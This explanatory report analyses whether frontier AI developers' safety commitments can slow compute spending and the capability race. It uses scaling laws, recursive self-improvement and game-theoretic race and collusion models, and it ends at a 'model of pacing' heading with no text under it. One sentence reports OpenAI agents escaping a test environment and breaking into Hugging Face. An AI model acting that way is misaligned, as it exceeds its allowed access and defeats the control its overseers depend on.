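# Can safety commitments among AI developers slow compute investment and the capability race?

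## What is to be slowed, and by whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They spend heavily on compute, the computing power used to train and run models and do experiments, and each is under pressure not to fall behind the others. Several have made safety commitments, which are voluntary public promises to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions. On a single day in September 2026, the leaders of four of these companies endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

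The pace of AI development is how fast the best models become more capable. This differs from how often companies release products. A company can release a new version every month with little change in capability, or keep a much stronger model in-house for half a year.

### The developers

The group is small, but its exact membership is unclear. Berkowitz counted four "biggest AI labs": Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counted roughly five. Meta is a likely fifth. Its chief scientist was among the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

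The top developers are very close together. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 46, the best score for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), although Moonshot had not yet published the parameters. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12, but some of that growth may come from the new version of the index, which relies more on private questions.

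A point on this index doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, and newer models have come out since. Still, with one point between the two leaders, neither could stop for long without leaving the other in first place. Anthropic acknowledges this in *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of the company's own research AI now does. It says a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

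### How developers build a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text or code and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this process, and that other methods mainly harness it.

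The score for pretraining is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better. The loss for a text is the average over all its tokens, which is also called the log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so 0.69 becomes 2 and 1.39 becomes 4. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.

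According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training helps the model access it. Post-training includes imitation of good examples, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the compute at this stage goes into producing the attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

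During and after training, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test what the model can do, whether it would help someone cause harm, and how it behaves when it works alone. Testing usually needs much less compute than training, but it takes time, and a developer in a hurry can cut it short.

Employees often get a model before the public does. Anthropic's charts of its own engineers' work mark internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's launch. Once employees have access, the model can help build its successor. After release, every answer it gives customers also uses compute. Experiments compete for the same chips throughout, because researchers test ideas on smaller models before using them in a large training run.

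In pretraining, a scaling law links compute to progress. When developers increase model size, data and compute together, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Each time compute grows by the same factor, training removes about the same fraction of the loss that it can still remove. If each tenfold increase removes a tenth of that loss, a developer that starts from one unit of compute needs ten units for the first improvement, a hundred for the second and a thousand for the third. Steady progress by this route therefore requires spending to grow exponentially. OpenAI's staff treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in compute, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on remarks by the team behind that model.

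The scaling law has two limits that matter for any attempt to slow progress through compute. It predicts loss well, but particular skills, such as repairing a large program, are much harder to forecast. It also holds only for a given combination of data and algorithm. Improving either one lowers the loss at every level of compute, so the same chips produce a stronger model.

OpenAI's own figures show why the second limit is important. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The chart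 plots the results against date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that version, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from more chips and how much from better methods.

### Four ways to slow down

A developer can delay a model's release. This protects people outside the company from harm the model might do or help others do, but it barely slows research if employees keep using the model. It could even speed research up, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead, although the lost revenue would tend to slow it.

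A developer can instead delay or slow training by postponing a run or training a smaller model, so that for a while no one has the stronger model. However, researchers can use the wait to improve the training recipe, and the later run then starts with a better recipe than it would have had.

A developer can also train and sell a model but not use it to build the next one, a limit that customers might not notice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer may not use a much stronger model to improve future models.

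Finally, a developer can spend less on chips. This affects every stage, from early experiments to serving customers, but only after a delay, because the chips already in its data centers keep working.

A company can do one of these things without the others. It may withhold a model amid great publicity while it trains the next one on schedule, hands more research to AI and doubles its order for chips. A call for pacing doesn't make clear which of them a company has in mind. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

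### Delays and speed limits

How long a slowdown lasts matters as much as what it covers. During a three-month delay, for example, the capability of the best model stays flat, and afterwards it rises as fast as before. Every later level of capability arrives three months late, so a level due in January 2028 arrives in April 2028, and one due in January 2030 arrives in April 2030.

A speed limit slows progress for as long as it applies. If it halves the rate of progress from January 2027, the level due in January 2028 arrives a year late, and the level due in January 2030 arrives three years late, in January 2033. The delay keeps growing until the limit ends. Progress then returns to its old rate and the accumulated delay remains, though it may shrink if developers spent the slow years stockpiling chips and ideas.

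Delaying one stage of AI development can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause in AI research, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this a slight underestimate. A 14-day waiting period before each new model could assist AI research had a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

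For a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delay was about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second. In both cases the delay grows from one milestone to the next, as expected under a speed limit. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because they are medians of very wide distributions and the longer version generously assumes a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The finding that postponing training by six weeks delayed capability by only a few days is more reliable, because it follows from the rest of the research continuing.

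### Recursive self-improvement

Waiting periods make sense only because AI now takes part in AI research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the next round faster or better. Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum. It ranges from models that write code for filtering training data, which companies have used for years, to "full RSI", which no model can do yet. In full RSI, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement.

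Automation has gone furthest in engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. Constantin reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

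Models are also good at running well-defined experiments. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Models are weaker at judging what to try next, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, and asked models for a better next step. A second model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. Where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom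 America reported.

How much all this speeds up progress is uncertain. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the work properly.

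When one part of a job speeds up, the slow parts limit the overall speed, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of code has become one of these slow parts. If AI took over both review and the choice of experiments, that limit would disappear, and Anthropic expects that the pace of research would then depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. Restrictions on the use of AI in research would therefore do the most good before that point, while limits on chips would matter more after it.

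The prospect of AI building its own successors made the pace of development a pressing question in 2026. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. This was the first of his two reasons to slow down. Faster research leaves less time to examine each model before it starts work on the next. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can, so extra time would be more useful now.

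Developers also postpone things for reasons unrelated to safety. Training runs fail, chips arrive late, and a product may not be good enough to sell. If a company would have waited anyway, its promise has slowed nothing. A promise may still have slowed a good deal in a year of rapid progress, if progress would otherwise have been even faster. The question is therefore whether developers' promises lead to later release, later or slower training, less use of AI in AI research, or less spending on chips than there would have been without them.

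## How competition rewards speed over safety

A developer that slows down alone bears the commercial cost itself, while any reduction in danger benefits everyone, including rivals that carried on and whose models remain as dangerous as before. Each developer therefore goes faster than it would if it could rely on the others to slow down, a pattern known as race dynamics. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

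Some people in the AI race consider it very dangerous. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work (making AI systems act as their developers intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Simple mathematical models help explain how people who understand the danger can still take part in the race.

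### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Cutting safety by 0.1 therefore raises a team's score as much as an extra 0.1 of capability would.

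A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Axios reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came close to that last view in September 2026, when he argued that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

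Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win by choosing a level just below s − D. Its expected value is then about s − D, its chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, for an expected value of s − se. The runner-up does better by choosing the lower safety level when s − D is greater than s − se, which means s is greater than D/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most D/e without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

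With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise safety only to 0.2 before the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.2, both options are worth 0.1, so the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting the leader. Lowering enmity to 0.2 raises the leader's maximum safety to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 50%. In both cases, the leader accepts the risk to stay ahead, even though it knows the odds and would lose everything in a disaster.

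Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and then ask how often narrow leads occur. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, teams differ little in capability, and skimping on safety can easily decide the race. They also compare cases where teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

If the teams have no information, all n of them choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, an average loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

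For µ = 1, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row, mainly because it narrows the gap between the leaders. With each team's capability between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. But adding teams reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

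More information also tends to raise the risk. A team that knows nothing chooses a safety level suited to an average position, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on µ and e. Public knowledge is somewhat safer at e = 0.5 in the table, but at high µ it is the most dangerous of the three information levels.

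Frontier developers most closely match the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is known. They sell their AI models, independent firms test and rank them, and in October 2026 the top two were one point apart on Artificial Analysis' index. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers have little room for safety when the lead is small and well known. Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy because, as they point out, it also makes trust and agreements harder to build. They put more hope in reducing enmity, for instance by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

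### Three reasons to hurry

Enmity combines several motives in one number. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates them for three companies in a period of rapid progress. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Using a larger share shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

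In one example, a company that waits one more month loses 0.25% of its expected value to discounting, because later profits are worth less than earlier ones. It loses another 2.5% because arriving later lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize, the extra value that goes to the market leader. The total private cost is 2.75%.

Waiting lowers the total hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe could happen, added up over the whole period. If all three companies took the extra month, the total hazard would fall by V. A company that waits alone lowers it by only a third of V, because the other two are still going at full speed. It waits only if a third of V is more than 2.75%, which means V must exceed about 8.3%.

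Gan divides this 8.3% into three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.50 points arise because each company ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. The threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

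A rule that set the same pace for all three companies would remove most of the pressure to rush. Slowing down together would not change any company's chance of winning the prize, so the companies would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the hazard by more than 0.25%. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

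The share of this difference due to the contest depends on which motive is removed from the model first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first start counting all the harm they cause, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the motives' effects multiply. Better odds of winning are worth only 2.5% a month to a company, but a company that waits alone gets only a third of the safety benefit, so the contest raises the threshold by three times that amount.

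These sizes depend on assumptions, not on measurements of how much companies want to win. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research, and then made the contest just strong enough to produce that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and harm to others explain the assumed speed without any contest. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk should be higher for a period of rapid progress than for the future in general.

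The scenario is more useful for comparing policies. When one company adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as when the rule binds every company. If every company raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies race harder because the danger is lower, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that leaves each company free to choose its speed.

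In this scenario, halving research's share of compute from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 to 22 months. The delay is small because research speed scales with the square root of compute, so half the compute gives about 70% of the speed, and because the total supply of compute doubles every six months regardless.

Complete openness would slow companies as much as the common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, each company's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model excludes.

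*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is about as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, a larger number of companies shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

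Their results also complicate the case for limiting compute. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because some of the extra resources go into safety. In that case, restricting resources would slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous. UChicago Harris also reports that, in this model, rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to being slower and safer. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with the value that every surviving company keeps, but that if the prize is small, a small step back by one company can make them speed up.

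### Where the assumptions fail

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the first team to finish takes everything. So far the AI market has worked differently. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (February 2026) described supremacy as fleeting even while Anthropic's Claude was disrupting financial markets and changing how founders built startups. A lead that may last only months justifies less risk than a permanent one. Gan allows for this by giving a company that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

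Developers may still act as if there will be one winner. Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead grow by itself, and a company that expects this has a reason to race now, even if every earlier lead disappeared and even if its expectation is wrong.

The model also treats the race as a single decision. Developers actually release one AI system after another and can respond to what their rivals do, which gives them ways to reward restraint. But repetition can also weaken safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others' last cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices in a two-player game.

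Safety measures do not always slow a developer down. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had unilaterally introduced safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs". Carelessness can also cause delays. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios.

Competition discourages safety precautions more strongly the more money or time they require. Anthropic expected later safeguards to be much harder to introduce alone, and cited a finding by the research organization RAND that the highest level of security against model theft is "currently not possible". Pacing, which means deliberately slowing development, is by definition among the precautions that competition discourages most.

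### The race to the top

Competition might spread good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and it was a large part of his reason for founding Anthropic. A careful company develops and publishes safety techniques that others can copy. It also attracts researchers and customers who care about safety, so rivals have to match its practices to compete. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

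The best evidence for this comes from safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with frameworks and note that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for questions about biological weapons.

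The safety practices that spread were mostly paperwork and safeguards that were easy to adopt. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the part of its framework that could have delayed it the most, a pledge to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It feared that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This is the same reasoning as in the model of the race.

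Under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger protections only if others do so or if it has a clear lead. It will also try to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same. Williams and Freund on balance favor the change, which they consider more honest than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

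Another difficulty is that the strategy seems to require speed. Amodei argues that a company can do more to raise others' safety standards when it leads, though it keeps some influence when it doesn't, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby drives its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers the safety standards at the "top" badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the acceleration, especially since a company can set an example from second place.

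In the race model, a larger lead leaves more room for safety, so a careful developer far in front could take more precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same enmity, but if teams differ, the e in D/e is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to cut corners. A careful leader with a hostile rival close behind therefore has no more room for safety than a careless leader would. A careful developer can do more good in second place. If it would accept a rival's safe win, with an enmity of 0.2 where another company's would be 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2, as long as no third company is close.

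This assumes that the leader understands the danger and wants to use its lead to make development safer. The strongest reason for a careful company to lead is that another leader might not. But the argument works only if the careful company eventually gives up some of its lead for safety, and a company that is one point ahead has almost no lead to give up. Amodei himself wrote in September 2026 that investing in safety was no longer enough without pacing.

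### The case against racing

Defenders of racing usually argue that if one country could use AGI to dominate all the others, it would be reckless to let a rival country develop it first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) responds with an argument from self-interest, addressed mainly to governments, that racing is a bad choice even for the likely winner.

The model starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The payoffs then change in three steps. The table gives the payoffs for one side.

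| Stage of the argument | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a race for both sides. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, someone could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and people could gradually hand over control to AI. Laws and treaties against these dangers require time, which a race removes, and public debate, which is difficult when each side keeps its work secret.

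A race also makes safety research less useful. Tests for dangerous abilities have little value if the developer can't stop when a model fails them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

The second revision concerns the prize, domination, which may require AI many generations ahead of the rival's. Such a lead is hard to get and keep because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means protection against the most capable states. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. If AI began improving itself very quickly, the leader could gain a larger advantage, but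 it would also be more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would dominate.

At this stage, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but racing is still the safer choice against a rival that might race. The third revision, the gains from cooperation, turns the situation into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. If the other side holds back, holding back is worth 5 and racing 3. If the other side races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other side races is below two thirds. But the numbers are only meant to show the order of the outcomes, so the real threshold could be much lower or higher.

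The argument therefore depends on what each side expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a rival is more likely to race if the other side does. In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment, the movement of researchers between companies and countries, and the number of open-weight models. Their evidence is less reassuring about companies in late 2026, when the leaders themselves complain of a race.

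A company can profit from being first without dominating the world, so it has a commercial reason to race even if military domination is doubtful. In Gan's model, this commercial competition is enough to undo a voluntary agreement, because when all three companies move at the jointly best pace, each can still gain by speeding up. That makes it a prisoner's dilemma, whereas *Against racing to AGI* ends with a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, a company will hold back if it has good reason to believe that the others are doing so, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would speed up even then, unless it expected a penalty or retaliation from its rivals.

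## When rivals can hold one another to a slower pace

A company can expect retaliation only from rivals it will compete with again. Frontier developers compete repeatedly, so a company that breaks a commitment to slow down gains at first but may lose later, when its rivals retaliate.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Game theory describes one kind of agreement that needs no outside enforcer, in which each company keeps to the slower pace because it expects the others to speed up if it doesn't.

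### Restraint in a repeated game

Suppose two companies decide every month whether to hold back or race. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In any single month, a company earns more by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each company holds back as long as the other has always done so, and races forever after the other's first breach. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. How well it works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a company values next month's earnings relative to this month's. Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Cheating earns 5 in the first month and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

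Holding back is at least as good as cheating when the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for racing alone, R the payoff when both hold back, and P the payoff when both race. In this example, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. With a discount factor of 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7, so the slowdown fails.

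Interest rates alone would rarely push a company's discount factor, δ, below 0.5. The companies in Gan's model discount the future by 0.25% a month, which gives a δ of 0.9975. But δ must also include the chance that retaliation will still matter next month. If there is a 20% chance each month that one company's AI begins improving itself so fast that nobody can catch up, δ falls to about 0.8. Companies that expect recursive self-improvement soon therefore have less reason to hold back now, and even less if breaking the slowdown makes them more likely to be the company that nobody can catch.

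Economists worked out most of this theory to explain how firms keep prices high without a formal agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, describes a simplest case in which two firms sell the same product at a high price and each knows that undercutting the other would start a price war. The minimum discount factor is again 0.5. Regulators want to prevent this behavior, but the conditions that help firms sustain high prices should also help AI developers sustain a slower pace.

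Restraint is harder to sustain with more firms. With n firms, the minimum discount factor is 1 − 1/n, so it rises to 0.67 for three firms and 0.8 for five, roughly the number of frontier developers. Newcomers also weaken restraint. If there is a 25% chance in each period that an outsider enters and destroys the profits from restraint, the minimum for two firms rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. Market growth makes restraint easier to sustain because future profits are larger than today's. If the market grows by 50% per period, two firms need a discount factor of only 0.33.

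The AI market is growing, but it also innovates rapidly, which Ivaldi and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to collusion. A breakthrough can give one firm such an advantage that its rivals can no longer harm it much. In their basic model, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market at once, whereas an AI company that speeds up would win customers more gradually. The model's exact thresholds therefore don't carry over to AI, though the direction of each effect probably does.

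Restraint among rivals is also harder to sustain when their decisions are large and infrequent. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government buys vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers. When contracts are larger and rarer, each bidder has more to gain from undercutting the others, who must wait longer for a chance to respond. A very large training run similarly offers a big advantage to a company that breaks a slowdown, and a rival that hasn't prepared its own run may need months to respond.

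### How secrecy weakens restraint

The calculation so far assumes that each company learns of a breach within a month. If a company can race unseen for k months, it earns 5 a month until its rival responds. Holding back is then worthwhile only if δ to the power k is at least 0.5, which requires a δ of at least 0.79 when k is 3 and at least 0.94 when k is 12. A company with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep to the slowdown if its rival could detect a breach within three months, but not if detection took four. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same formula for firms that can change their prices only every k periods, since a slow response helps a cheater as much as slow detection does.

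Ambiguous evidence causes a different problem. In another of their examples, each firm sees only its own sales, and a sudden drop could mean either weak demand or a secret price cut. If firms never retaliated, everyone would cheat and blame weak demand. So they must start a price war after every drop, even when nobody has cheated, and they limit the damage by ending it after a fixed time. AI developers would face similar doubts if a rival's model suddenly improved, because the rival might have broken its promise or its researchers might have found a better algorithm. Retaliating against a discovery could end a slowdown that everyone had respected.

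*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop increasingly dangerous technology until they stop, after which they cannot restart. Only advancing the frontier creates risk, so companies that have stopped can safely keep selling what they have built. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. At that point, a company can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

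If one company stops and its rival is slow to detect this, the company that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. Below a certain speed of detection, neither company gains by stopping alone, so both race forever and disaster is certain. Above that speed, both eventually stop, but each wants to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so they race for longer than they should. Faster detection shortens this delay.

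Whether companies stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company suspects that its rival will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no company gains by changing only its own) ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. Better detection can make matters worse here, because a company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and stopping at once may no longer be an equilibrium. Even faster detection makes it one again.

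Governments face the same difficulty in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that decide at each review date whether to pause or secretly advance. Both would rather pause together than advance together, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring doesn't help if it detects an advance only after the country that advanced has pulled ahead. A country will spend no more on monitoring than the value it expects from cooperation, so two governments that see little danger in a race won't spend much on it.

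### A model of pacing

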